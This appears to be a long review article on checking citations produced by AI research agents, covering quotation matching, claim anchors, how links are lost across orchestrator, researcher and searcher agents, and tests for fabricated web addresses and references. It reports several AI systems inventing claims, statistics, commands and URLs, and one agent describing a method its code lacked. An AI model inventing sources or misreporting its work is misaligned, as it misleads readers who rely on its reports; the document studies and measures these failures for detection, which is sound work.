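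A claim may also come back without a citation. The guide tells developers who extract data fields to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because "The API doesn't guarantee either". If a prompt demands only structured data in JSON, the answer may have few citations or none. Scanned PDFs without extractable text can't be cited, and neither can images or the title and context that a developer can attach to a document. The model can therefore use a publication date that appears only in the attached context, but it can't cite that context as the source.

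A valid pointer may lead to a passage that doesn't fully support the claim. Willison tried the feature on one of his own posts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model. The model wrote that "the GPT-4 barrier was completely broken" and cited 243 characters of the post. The cited text gives the right numbers of organisations and models, but it begins with relief that "this has changed completely", and the reader needs the preceding text to learn what "this" was.

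At launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature improved "recall accuracy" by up to 15 per cent over most custom-built alternatives in its internal tests. Endex, a financial software company and customer, said that its source hallucinations and formatting problems had fallen from 10 per cent to zero. The feature's design should prevent invented sources, so a rate of zero for those is expected. Neither figure measures how often the cited passages supported the claims.

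### Matching a quotation against its source

Many agents work without such a feature. The model types out the quotation, and software then searches the source for it. Current models copy well. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from four medical guidelines and to give a quotation for every claim. Eleven of the models attached a verbatim quotation to over 90 per cent of their claims. All 682 quotations from Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the source character for character, but only 69 per cent of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, passed a somewhat looser test.

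The test must allow small differences, because a search for the exact string would reject genuine quotations over details that no reader would notice, such as curly quotation marks in the source and straight ones in the quotation. Software therefore normalises both texts before comparing them. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) gives a typical procedure: convert variant characters to a standard form, turn every kind of hyphen into the same one, rejoin words split at the end of a line, and reduce any run of spaces and line breaks to a single space. Each step loses some precision. For example, the procedure also drops hyphens between letters, so it treats "re-sign" and "resign" as the same word.

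A search can miss a real quotation if it doesn't account for how the source text is stored. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports a software search of a database of species descriptions for 5.4 million quotations that a model had taken from them. About 90 per cent matched. Some of the rest failed because the database stored a backslash before every quotation mark and the search did not allow for it. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that the model invented a quotation, at least until someone has checked a sample of the failures.

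The quoted words should also come from one unbroken stretch of text. Suppose the annual report reads, "Household use fell in the north of the town. In the south it rose by 18 per cent." A model could join two genuine fragments to produce "Household use fell ... by 18 per cent", although the 18 per cent was a rise in the south.

Requiring a quotation to match a single stretch of text is too strict for some documents, however. The model used to build *GRACE* (2026), a dataset on Canadian law, often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, as a lawyer might. A plain search would have treated these quotations as fabricated, so the researchers accepted a quotation if each fragment occurred verbatim in the act. *One Scale, Four Texts* also requires fragments to reach a minimum length, appear in their original order and lie close together. The misleading Tarnwick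 quotation might pass both tests. Storing each fragment as a separate passage, with its own position, would at least show the reader where the gap is.

Whole quotations need a minimum length too, since "18 per cent" would match any page containing that figure. Long quotations need checking to the end. In *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), software tested only the first 120 characters of each segment, and the paper cautions that passing is not full verbatim verification. A quotation with a number changed after the first 120 characters of a segment would still pass.

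Text is hard to extract from PDFs because the format stores where characters sit on the page but often not the order in which to read them. The extracted text may run across two columns, have a page header in the middle of a sentence, or reduce a table to loose numbers. *Attributable by Construction* deals with imperfect text by accepting the most similar passage in the source if the similarity is above a threshold. This allows genuine quotations to match garbled text, but it also risks accepting wrong numbers. Changing "123 litres" to "132 litres" in the Tarnwick quotation leaves more than 95 per cent of the characters unchanged.

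A web page may change after the agent quotes it. If the utility corrects its figures in May, a quotation the agent copied in March will no longer match the live page, and the agent will appear to have misquoted it. If the quotation matches the snapshot but not the live page, the page has changed, and someone should find out why before relying on the old figure.

Those problems mostly make the test reject good quotations, but it can also accept misleading ones that leave out context. If the annual report states, "The board no longer accepts the estimate that household use fell by 18 per cent," then "household use fell by 18 per cent" passes because it is an exact, unbroken match of reasonable length. An interface can help readers catch this by using the position field to show the surrounding text.

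More often, the quotation is accurate but supports only part of the claim. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached verbatim quotations to 98.0 per cent of its claims, but a model acting as judge found that they fully supported only 37.1 per cent, compared with 75.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. In one example, Opus 5 advised starting low-dose aspirin "from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quotation covered the dose and the purpose, not the week.

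When the judge model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, it found enough of the missing evidence to raise the share of supported claims to 85.1 per cent. Opus 5 had mostly quoted too little rather than made things up. It also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which explains only part of the gap.

Some systems therefore add a second test after the string match. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which software checks that each quotation is in its passage, and a separate model then judges what the quotation establishes without being told which side it was meant to help. When the procedure reached a verdict, it was correct 77 to 81 per cent of the time. The test used small open models and prepared evidence, and real web pages would be harder to quote from. The paper repeats a caution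 from the makers of GAVEL, a similar system, that a quotation can appear in the source and still not mean what the claim needs it to mean.

### Rejecting claims without an anchor

A system can store full records for some claims and none for others, so several designers require every claim to have an anchor, which identifies the supporting passage in the source. *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (Bouzinier and Etin, 2026) defines a format for recording findings from genetics papers. Every finding must have a page number and a key phrase from the source, typically under fifteen words, and software rejects any annotation containing a finding without them. In a pilot with six papers, all 95 findings had an anchor, though Bouzinier and Etin note that this is a consequence of the rule rather than a result.

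The evidence items still needed review, even with the anchors. An AI assistant drafted nine of the pilot's items, and the human curator edited five of them. The edits mostly changed how the assistant had classified a study or rated its credibility, and a key phrase isn't enough to determine either.

Qian and colleagues' system GANDR applies a similar rule to legal answers. One model, the Drafter, writes in a fixed order (conclusion, rule, explanation, application, conclusion) and has to cite a retrieved passage for each claim in the explanation and application. A simple program checks the structure and the labels. If a draft fails, the Drafter tries again, for up to three rounds. If no draft passes, the system returns the answer marked as not passed. In the tests, 98.6 per cent of runs passed in the first round and the remaining 13 never passed. GANDR reached 70.8 per cent strict accuracy,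 against 59.5 for the best alternative, but its lead shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2 when GPT-5.4 replaced the small open model.

A second model, the Critic, receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the Drafter's reasoning, and gives a verdict on each claim. The verdicts are shown to the reader and don't affect whether the answer passes. In one case, the draft cited a clause about sharing revenue for the claim that a contract did not address ownership of intellectual property. The citation's label was valid and the structural check passed, but the Critic marked the claim as unsupported.

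That claim would have been awkward to record under any of these rules, because no single passage can show that a contract lacks a particular clause. The evidence is the whole document and a search that found nothing. Requiring a single passage encourages the model to attach an irrelevant one. A better record would have a separate type of entry for such claims, with the snapshot and the search terms instead of a quotation.

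Meng and colleagues extend this approach by setting different evidence rules for four types of claim. A claim about what earlier research showed must cite a work that exists in a scholarly database and whose content matches the claim. A number must trace to a recorded output, such as a line in an experiment's log. A description of a method must match the code. A conclusion, such as "outperforms the baseline by 5 per cent", must follow from other claims that have their own evidence.

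In ScientistOne, the writing model first produces a plain narrative in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, a score file or a reference. A program checks the tags, and another model looks for exaggeration and contradictions. Once the paper is complete, the Claim Verifier checks every claim again, because rewording can break a link between a claim and its source. It compares numbers with the logs and has a model compare descriptions of other people's work with the abstracts. The system then rewrites or removes claims that fail.

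Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched their log lines. Meng and colleagues found at most four real mismatches among the 12 failures. The check also raised false alarms, for example by treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. But it allows a difference of 5 per cent, so a claim of 18 per cent would pass if the log line had 17.2. As described, it compares the numbers and not what they measure, so a tag that points to the wrong experiment could also pass. One of the 15 papers described a solver guided by a language model, although the code contained none, and the false description remained in the final version.

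The system strips the tags from the finished paper. This makes the text cleaner, but readers who have only the paper are left with ordinary references. Keeping the tags in a file alongside the paper would be more useful to them.

### The Auditable Autonomous Research proposal

Each of these systems has its own format, so an auditor cannot compare one with another. Rasheed and colleagues propose a common standard, Auditable Autonomous Research, which represents a report as a graph. The nodes are sources, claims and the reasoning steps between them. Each reasoning step is labelled as deduction, induction or synthesis, and with the name of the model that produced it. Each connection is labelled to show whether one node supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another, and "supports" connections also have a strength between 0 and 1. A reviewer audits a claim by following the connections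 from its node back to the sources.

The record in the table does not include reasoning steps. If the agent concluded from Tarnwick and three other towns that smart meters save water, no passage contains that conclusion. The graph would link the four sources to an inductive step and that step to the claim, so a reviewer could accept every source and still reject the step.

Two of the proposal's four measures are provenance coverage and provenance soundness, which count claims with a traceable source and citations whose source entails the claim. Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses:

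CTran = |*D*| / |*K*|

where *K* is the set of contradictions among the sources and *D* the set that the system detected and reported. If the agent's sources on Tarnwick conflict on three points and the report mentions one, the score is one third. The remaining measure, audit effort, is the average number of minutes that an expert needs to verify a claim, given the graph and the sources.

Contradiction transparency is the hardest of these to compute, because somebody has to find all the contradictions to know *K*. If software that missed a conflict when writing the report also compiles the list, the score will be too high. Measuring audit effort requires paying experts and timing them. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as a cheaper substitute, but one dense page of statistics can take longer to check than five short news items.

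The case for the standard rests largely on what existing standards, especially W3C PROV, leave out. PROV treats Tarnwick's PDF and the finished report as entities, fetching and writing as activities, and the software that did both as an agent. The resulting record can show that the report came from a run that used the PDF, but it would be the same if the model had ignored page 37 and made up the number.

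Rasheed and colleagues direct some of their criticism at how people use PROV. They also call it a foundation for queries such as which sources support a given claim, and complain that current research agents do not implement PROV. A developer could probably treat each claim as a PROV entity and add the missing relations, so the new graph may be better understood as an extension of PROV than as an alternative to it.

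They also answer the objection that better models will make all this unnecessary. Readers, they argue, need to know which source backs which statement even when every statement is true. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this argument. GPT-5 mini, a small model, fully supported 78.3 per cent of its claims, about twice the share for the much larger Opus 5. Providing good evidence seems to depend on how a model quotes its sources as well as on its general ability, and most models improved when Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require quotations for every point of a claim.

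Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection that graphs cost too much to maintain by arguing that automated checks run in milliseconds per claim, while manual checking can cost more than writing the report. Looking up a label or matching a string is that fast, but judging whether a passage supports a claim usually takes another call to a model. GANDR, with its Critic, cost about three times as much to run as the best single-model alternative. Rasheed and colleagues want the checks to run while the agent is writing, because a later audit cannot recover reasoning that nobody stored.

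## How links are lost when several agents write one report

A provenance record is useless to readers if it never reaches the agent that writes the final text. A fact may pass through three other agents first, and each usually sees only what the previous one handed over.

### One fact, three agents

Suppose page 37 of Tarnwick's invented annual report reads, "In homes that had not changed hands, average household use fell from 150 to 123 litres a day." A searcher, which condenses the pages a web search returns, shortens this to "household use fell by 18 per cent" and loses the condition. A researcher, which writes notes from several such summaries, puts the fall and the cost of the meters in one sentence but cites only the news item that gave the cost. An orchestrator, which assigns the work and assembles the report, then rewrites the note to fit a paragraph and may leave out that citation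 too. It can't restore the condition without reopening the annual report, and there is no sign in the note that anything is missing.

Losses like the first one are common. In *KEEP-Bench*, Man, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models shorten 4,102 texts averaging about 3,100 tokens (roughly 2,300 words). They counted a result as faithful only if it kept every fact needed for a given question, including conditions and views that appeared in a single sentence. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, was faithful in 66.8 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 61.6 per cent, although the models had seen examples of the kind of detail to keep. Neither is a frontier model, but developers often use small, cheap models as the searcher.

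Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced real chains of this kind in their August 2026 paper *Who is the Agent to Blame?* In one run of Nvidia's AI-Q, the search tool summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment, found in none of them, to feed the office's tracking data into joint databases. The researcher accurately repeated what the search tool had supplied and attached web addresses. The orchestrator faithfully passed it on as "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" and cited three real articles.

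Rewriting can also make a made-up claim harder to recognise. In another run, the researcher invented commands for scheduling capacity on Google's cloud service. Anyone who typed them in would have discovered this, but the orchestrator reduced the commands to a vague remark about "scheduled bounds on node pools" and kept the citation to Google's official documentation.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

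Checking the final report against its sources would catch the Space Force claim but not show which agent invented it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compare each sentence with the material given to the agent that wrote it. For this test, they assume that the material is true and correctly cited, so an agent that accurately repeats a falsehood passes.

A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first discards sentences that need no citation. The others go through five steps.

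1. The judge copies out every passage of the input that supports the sentence, and software confirms that the copies are verbatim. If the passages together do not fully support the sentence, the verdict is *hallucination*.
2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage, since a citation may stand a sentence or a paragraph away.
3. Software removes the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the verdict is *uncited input reliance*.
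4. The judge looks for the citations that belong to the sentence itself. If it has none, the verdict is *uncited output*.
5. Software keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these do not support it, the verdict is *insufficient citations*. Otherwise the sentence passes.

AI-Q's orchestrator made all four errors:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | It drew conclusions about food spending from a Japanese consumer study, and parts of them appeared in none of its notes |
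| Uncited input reliance | It explained how to inspect a trading model's attention, using a researcher's note that had no citation |
| Uncited output | It described Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 policy on its holdings and dropped the note's citation to the shareholder letter |
| Insufficient citations | It gave average durations for central banks' reserves and cited one document, but the note had taken them from another |

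A hallucination in this sense may still be true. The page cited for the food claim does discuss some of the points missing from the notes, so the model had probably learned them in training. The test checks for hallucinations first and stops at the first verdict, so an invented sentence without a citation counts only as a hallucination.

For snippets that software copies verbatim from a page, a simpler test checks whether the whole page supports the snippet, in case it has lost its context.

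To check the method, two graduate students labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The software's label matched theirs exactly for 76 per cent of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the software and the students and 0.71 between the two students. The annotation guidelines describe sentences from final reports, so people had tested the software only on the orchestrator's writing, though it also produced the figures for searchers' and researchers' notes.

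### Where the errors began

Hirsch and colleagues tested the three open-source systems that ranked highest in May 2026 on DeepResearch Bench, a set of research tasks. AI-Q used GPT-5.2 as orchestrator and a small open model, Nemotron Nano 30B, as researcher. MS-Agent used models ranging from GPT-5 nano for the searcher to GPT-5 for the orchestrator, and had a separate reporter to draft the chapters. TrajectoryKit used gpt-oss-20b, another small open model, throughout. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each of 20 tasks. The table gives the percentage of sampled sentences or snippets with an error.

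| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| Reporter | – | 61.6 | – |
| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Searcher, snippets | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |

The searchers with the lowest error rates handle one document at a time. AI-Q's search tool combines up to three pages into one summary and had an error rate of 62.0 per cent. Combining documents is the likely cause, although a different model wrote these summaries. TrajectoryKit's searcher condenses single pages, as MS-Agent's does, but made errors far more often, which suggests that its weaker model was the cause.

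Not every faulty note ends up in the report, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors back from the report. They took the sentences that failed the usual test of citation recall (recall was 58.7 per cent for AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit) and ran the local test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator had made an error, they attributed the failure to it. If not, they tested the agent that had written the supporting passage, and so on back to the original documents.

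In AI-Q, 200 of the errors in final reports (84.7 per cent) began at the orchestrator and another 35 at the researcher. Hallucinations made up about 31 per cent of all the errors and almost the same share of the orchestrator's errors. Most of the orchestrator's errors were therefore in the citations for claims that its notes supported.

Most of the errors were traced to the orchestrator, even though its own error rate was less than half the researcher's. One reason is that many of the researcher's bad sentences never reached the report. Another is that the trace works backwards from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, only the orchestrator's error is counted. So a flawless orchestrator would probably remove fewer than 84.7 per cent of the errors.

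MS-Agent's errors were split almost evenly between the orchestrator and the reporter. Some of its final reports cited internal notes by codes such as "02e74b", which mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, every error began at the orchestrator, and 95 per cent were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attributed to a real source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still received a quality score competitive with MS-Agent's on the benchmark.

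### Long chains or weak models

Hallucinations made up 79 per cent of the AI-Q researcher's errors but 31 per cent of the orchestrator's. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the orchestrator's stronger model explains this difference more than its place in the chain does, but note that they did not swap the models to test this.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) compared models by having each pass a brief containing twelve facts through six hand-overs, in five formats. DeepSeek-V4-Flash preserved at least 97.3 per cent of the facts in every format, whereas a small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61 and 82 per cent. A long chain alone is therefore not enough to cause facts to be lost. But these models were told to pass on everything, whereas a searcher or researcher has to condense, and the models in *KEEP-Bench* failed when they had to condense.

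Zeng also replaced a name with a false one halfway along the small model's chains. The false name survived to the end in 83 to 100 per cent of the chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief contradicted it, so no later agent could have noticed it without going back to the original.

Asking for a reader-friendly version at the end doesn't restore lost details. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 AI retellings and then told the model to present the result to a person. This final step changed the average number of surviving details only from 8.7 to 8.8. Place names and quantities were among the details that survived best, so a precise figure in a report is weak evidence that its context also survived.

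### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes separately on 50 tasks. The first replaced the researcher's notes with raw snippets from the pages the notes cited, so the orchestrator read the system's most reliable material instead of its least reliable. The second added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
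|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Raw snippets | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Instruction | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points and precision by 3 to 7. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points for recall and 2 to 3 for precision, so the recall gains could be chance. The precision gain from snippets is the most convincing result. All versions answered the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison might show whether the gains are real, but the paper doesn't report one.

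Telling the orchestrator to cite everything reduced uncited output from 48 to 13 per cent of its errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 per cent, so the other two kinds made up a larger share than before. Perhaps the orchestrator followed the instruction by attaching citations that did not cover the whole claim.

The error rates by agent come from only 20 tasks. That is enough to establish that AI-Q's researcher's notes (70.8 per cent) have a higher error rate than its snippets (3.8 per cent), but not that they have a higher rate than the search tool's summaries (62.0 per cent). The orchestrator's rate of 30.9 per cent would have a margin of about 6.5 points either way if its 193 sampled sentences were independent, but the margin is probably wider because sentences from the same report tend to share faults. AI-Q's recall was 58.7 per cent on the 20 tasks and 64.5 per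 cent on the 50, a difference as large as the gain from either change. The study has no single-agent system for comparison, so it shows where these three systems lose links but not whether dividing the work caused the losses.

### Finding the faulty step

The local test needs a record of everything each agent received, but many logs keep only what agents produced. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an automated investigator on 220 failed runs of general-purpose and coding agents. With full records, it identified the responsible agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the exact step in 30.3 per cent. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to about 54 and 17 per cent.

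Models rarely find where an error started, even when they can read the whole run. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by research agents and found harmful errors in 67.7 per cent of them. More than a third of the runs that ended in a correct answer contained a harmful error. Typically, an agent accepted a claim on weak evidence and then treated it as settled in later steps. Their auditing program, DRIFT, lists each claim, the step that introduced it, its evidence and the later steps that reuse it. DRIFT found the first error in 20 to 24 per cent of a 1,000-run test set, compared with 10 to 16 per cent for a model that only read the run.

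In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) separate the step that introduces an error from the steps that only carry it. They ask a model whether correcting a given step would have made the run succeed. Their method scored 3 to 4 points higher than the previous best methods at identifying the step that introduced the error. Hirsch and colleagues have an easier task, because citations and supporting passages mark the path back. Still, their software chose the same supporting passages as the annotators for only 75 per cent of sentences, and a trace through two agents requires two such choices.

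### Keeping the originals within reach

Developers can also avoid much of this tracing by storing the original evidence outside the agents' summaries. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, give an agent a short working summary that cites, by number, the observations behind its facts and hypotheses. The full observations stay in an archive that the agent can add to but not rewrite. When a test fails or the agent reopens finished work, ordinary software retrieves the observations linked to that work. On 150 coding tasks, recovering them raised the success rate from 80.0 to 86.9 per cent at almost no extra cost. Coding agents have failing tests to trigger the recovery, but a report agent with a wrong figure in its notes gets no such signal unless developers build in a check.

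Links can disappear when software shortens an agent's history. *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later* (2026) used recorded customer-service runs to measure how often an identifier needed later, such as an order number, was kept after shortening. The best method kept it in 66.4 per cent of cases, and random deletion kept it in 42.4 per cent. For an agent writing a report, the equivalent loss would be a source's label or web address.

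The system in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression* (2026) rejects any summary that it cannot trace to a source. It can also replace a record with a pointer to the stored original, and it verifies the original's identity, version and checksum before restoring it. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) proposes a database of complete runs that a developer could use to find which summary removed a needed piece of information.

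*VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to reports. For each finding, a reader agent copies a quotation of 200 to 500 characters into an evidence store with its web address. No other agent rewrites it. A planner assigns two to five of these records to each point, and the agent writing the section receives them in full. This should prevent most of the losses in AI-Q's chain, but VeriTrace's citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench was 68.5 per cent with one set of open models and 73.3 with another. WebWeaver, an earlier system, scored 78.3 with a different open model. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but a writing agent given the right quotation can evidently still write a sentence that claims more than the quotation supports. Zhao and colleagues warn that their system cannot fully prevent citations from drifting from their sources.

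## Checking that the cited source exists

A link that is kept through all these hand-overs must still point to a source that exists. This is the easiest part of a citation for software to check, because the software doesn't have to understand the claim. When a link fails, though, it is hard to tell whether the address was invented, the page has moved or been removed, or the site blocked the request.

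### Testing a web address

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) released urlhealth, a small program that sorts web addresses in three steps.

1. It requests the page's headers, the technical information that a server sends ahead of a page. If that fails, it can request the page itself.
2. It reads the status code, a three-digit number in the server's reply. 200 means success, 403 that the server refuses access, 404 that it has no such page, and 429 that the visitor has sent too many requests.
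3. After a 404, it asks the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, for a copy of that address from any date.

| Server's reply | Archived copy | Class | How the class can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Not checked | Live | The server sent an error page with a success code |
| 404 | Yes | Stale | The archive saved an error page, and the address never worked |
| 404 | No | Probably fabricated | The page existed, but the archive never saved it |
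| Anything else, or no reply | Not checked | Unknown | No verdict, so a person has to look |

In one test, the last class contained a fifth of the addresses, mostly because publishers and Reddit block or limit automated visitors. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these addresses in an automated browser and found a normal page for 32 per cent, a paywall or other barrier for 57 per cent, and a dead page for 11 per cent. They count the addresses that led to a barrier as not dead, but a barrier shows only that the site works. An invented article address on a publisher's site might produce the same screen.

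A checker can also make the opposite mistake and accept a missing page as live. This happens with soft error pages, which show visitors an error message but return the status code for success. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia articles and their sources, lists them among the obstacles to collecting cited pages, along with paywalls and pages that scripts build in the browser. If Tarnwick Water's website returns its home page for every unknown address, an invented address for the annual report will pass as live. A checker can guard against this by requesting a nonsense address on the same site and comparing the replies, or by looking for the report's title in the returned page.

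### Google's and OpenAI's research agents

Rao and colleagues applied a similar test to ten models and agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using answers that other researchers had collected for DeepResearch Bench in 2025. Between 5 and 18 per cent of the addresses returned an error or no reply. Between 3 and 13 per cent also had no archived copy, and Rao and colleagues class these as fabricated. The table shows five of the ten systems, all now old.

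| System | Addresses | Not resolving (%) | Stale (%) | Classed as fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 13.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |

Google's agent gave an average of 113 addresses per task, about 15 of which Rao and colleagues would class as fabricated. OpenAI's agent gave 41, including one or two they would class that way. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy, which suggests that it had found real pages through an outdated search index. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent could cite only pages it had visited, while Google's combined the patterns of several addresses into new ones, but they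 could not inspect either system to confirm this.

The paper's abstract gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but the counts it lists for them add up to 23,269. The larger number seems to cover all 23 systems in the dataset, 13 of which Rao and colleagues excluded.

They also tested 168,021 addresses that three models returned when answering 2,177 questions written by experts. The shares that did not resolve were 9.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.1. The paper doesn't divide these failures into stale and fabricated addresses. The addresses came from the search data returned alongside the answers, so some may belong to pages that the model found but never cited. Failures were most common in theology (11.4 per cent) and least common in business (5.4 per cent).

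### Why the fabrication rate is not a lower bound

Some of the errors in Rao and colleagues' method push their fabrication rates up, although they call the rates conservative lower bounds. They concede in a footnote that a real page counts as fabricated if it has disappeared and the Wayback Machine never saved it. Their main test also counted timeouts and failed connections as non-resolving. When they used a browser to open 65 addresses whose connections had failed, about half were not dead.

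Other errors lower the rates. An invented address counts as live if the site returns an error page with a success code, and it is left out of the count if the site returns a 403. Nobody has measured the net effect of all these errors, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

A rough correction shows how much the archive's gaps could matter. Let *N* be the share of addresses that do not resolve, *S* the share classed as stale, and *c* the fraction of vanished real pages that the archive holds. The archive then reveals only *c* of the real pages that have died, so their true share is *S*/*c*, and the share of fabricated addresses is

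*F* = *N* − *S*/*c*

If the archive holds 80 per cent of such pages, the rate for OpenAI's agent falls from 3.5 to 1.9 per cent and the rate for Google's from 13.3 to 12.0. If it holds 65 per cent, OpenAI's rate falls to about zero and Google's to 10.5. Google's rate is much higher in both cases, but OpenAI's agent may have invented hardly any addresses.

Coverage that low is plausible. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) estimates that a long-running series of crawls of German university websites captured 46 per cent of the reachable pages. *PixelConfig* (2026), a study of tracking code on websites, found recent Wayback Machine copies of 68 per cent of the code's configuration files on popular sites but only 18 per cent of those on health sites. Neither study measured coverage of the pages that agents cite.

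The correction changes nothing for four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4o search preview. None of the roughly 110 failed addresses from these models had an archived copy, and Rao and colleagues conclude that the models made them all up. A systematic fault would produce the same result, for example if the addresses ended in extra tracking text that the archive did not recognise.

### Saving a copy before the page disappears

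Even a link that worked when the agent wrote its report may soon fail, a problem known as link rot. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) quotes a Pew Research Center finding that 38 per cent of the web pages that existed in 2013 were inaccessible by October 2023. In the German university crawls, about 27 per cent of addresses turned over each year.

If an agent saves a snapshot of every page it opens, there is much less guesswork about missing pages, because readers can still open the snapshot after the page has gone. Snapshots also make invented addresses easier to catch. A cited address without a snapshot is one the agent never read, so software can reject it without consulting an outside archive.

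The agent can also ask an independent archive to save the page, since readers may not trust copies kept by the agent's operator. Rao and colleagues mention Perma.cc, which legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain and his co-authors proposed for legal citations. Outside archives often can't get past a paywall, though, and their copies can be incomplete. In *PixelConfig*'s samples, the archived copies lacked the tracking code for 51 per cent of the popular sites and 40 per cent of the health sites that used it. Charts and tables that a page loads by script could go missing in the same way.

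### Looking up papers and court cases

References to papers and court cases often have no web address, but they contain more details to compare with a database record. For papers, the usual catalogues are Crossref (where publishers register their articles), OpenAlex (a free index of research) and arXiv (a repository of preprints). For American court decisions, a checker can use CourtListener, a free database, though it lacks some real cases.

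İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, sets out a procedure for papers.

1. If the reference has a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, software looks up the title registered for it and compares that with the cited title.
2. If it has an arXiv number, software compares the cited title with the paper's first and latest titles, because authors sometimes rename papers.
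3. If neither identifier confirms the reference, software searches Crossref for the whole reference and OpenAlex for the title.
4. A title at least 85 per cent similar, letter by letter, counts as a match, and one between 50 and 85 per cent as a partial match. Below that, the result is "not found" if every search worked and "not checked" if any failed.

References without a clear match go through a second search that also compares the authors, and then to a person.

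The first step compares titles because a real identifier can belong to another work, just as the citation for Twigg pointed to a criminal case. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on a collection of genuine and faulty references. A program that only checked whether the DOI worked caught 22 per cent of the faulty ones.

*RefLens* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the DOI or arXiv number to download the cited paper, rather than only checking its catalogue entry. This also provides the text needed to check whether the paper supports the claim. The system does not bypass paywalls, so users have to add some papers by hand. Participants in a 35-person study rated it 4.15 out of 5 for information quality and trust, but the paper doesn't measure how often the system's verdicts are right.

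### A wrong detail or an invented work

Often the catalogue has an entry that is similar to the reference but not identical. The writer may have made a mistake in citing a real work, or a model may have assembled a work that doesn't exist. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a benchmark of 6,475 correct and 2,967 "fake" references with a rule that ignores this difference:

*S* = ∏<sub>*k*</sub> **1**[field *k* matches the record]

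The rule checks a reference's title, authors, address or identifier, venue and year. Each field scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't, and the scores are multiplied, so one wrong field makes the reference "fake". The rule allows for different ways of writing names and for preprints that a journal published later. But a real paper with one wrong author gets the same label as one that doesn't exist, so the label helps authors correct a bibliography but is misleading as a count of invented references.

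In *Lab Notes*, Sadeghi and Khajavi describe checking 725 citations in physics reports written by their company's research agent. Ten had a wrong detail, such as a cut-off address or the wrong DOI, and two were invented. The company then had ordinary software, instead of the model, build the reference list, and a check of 907 citations found two wrong details and no invented citations.

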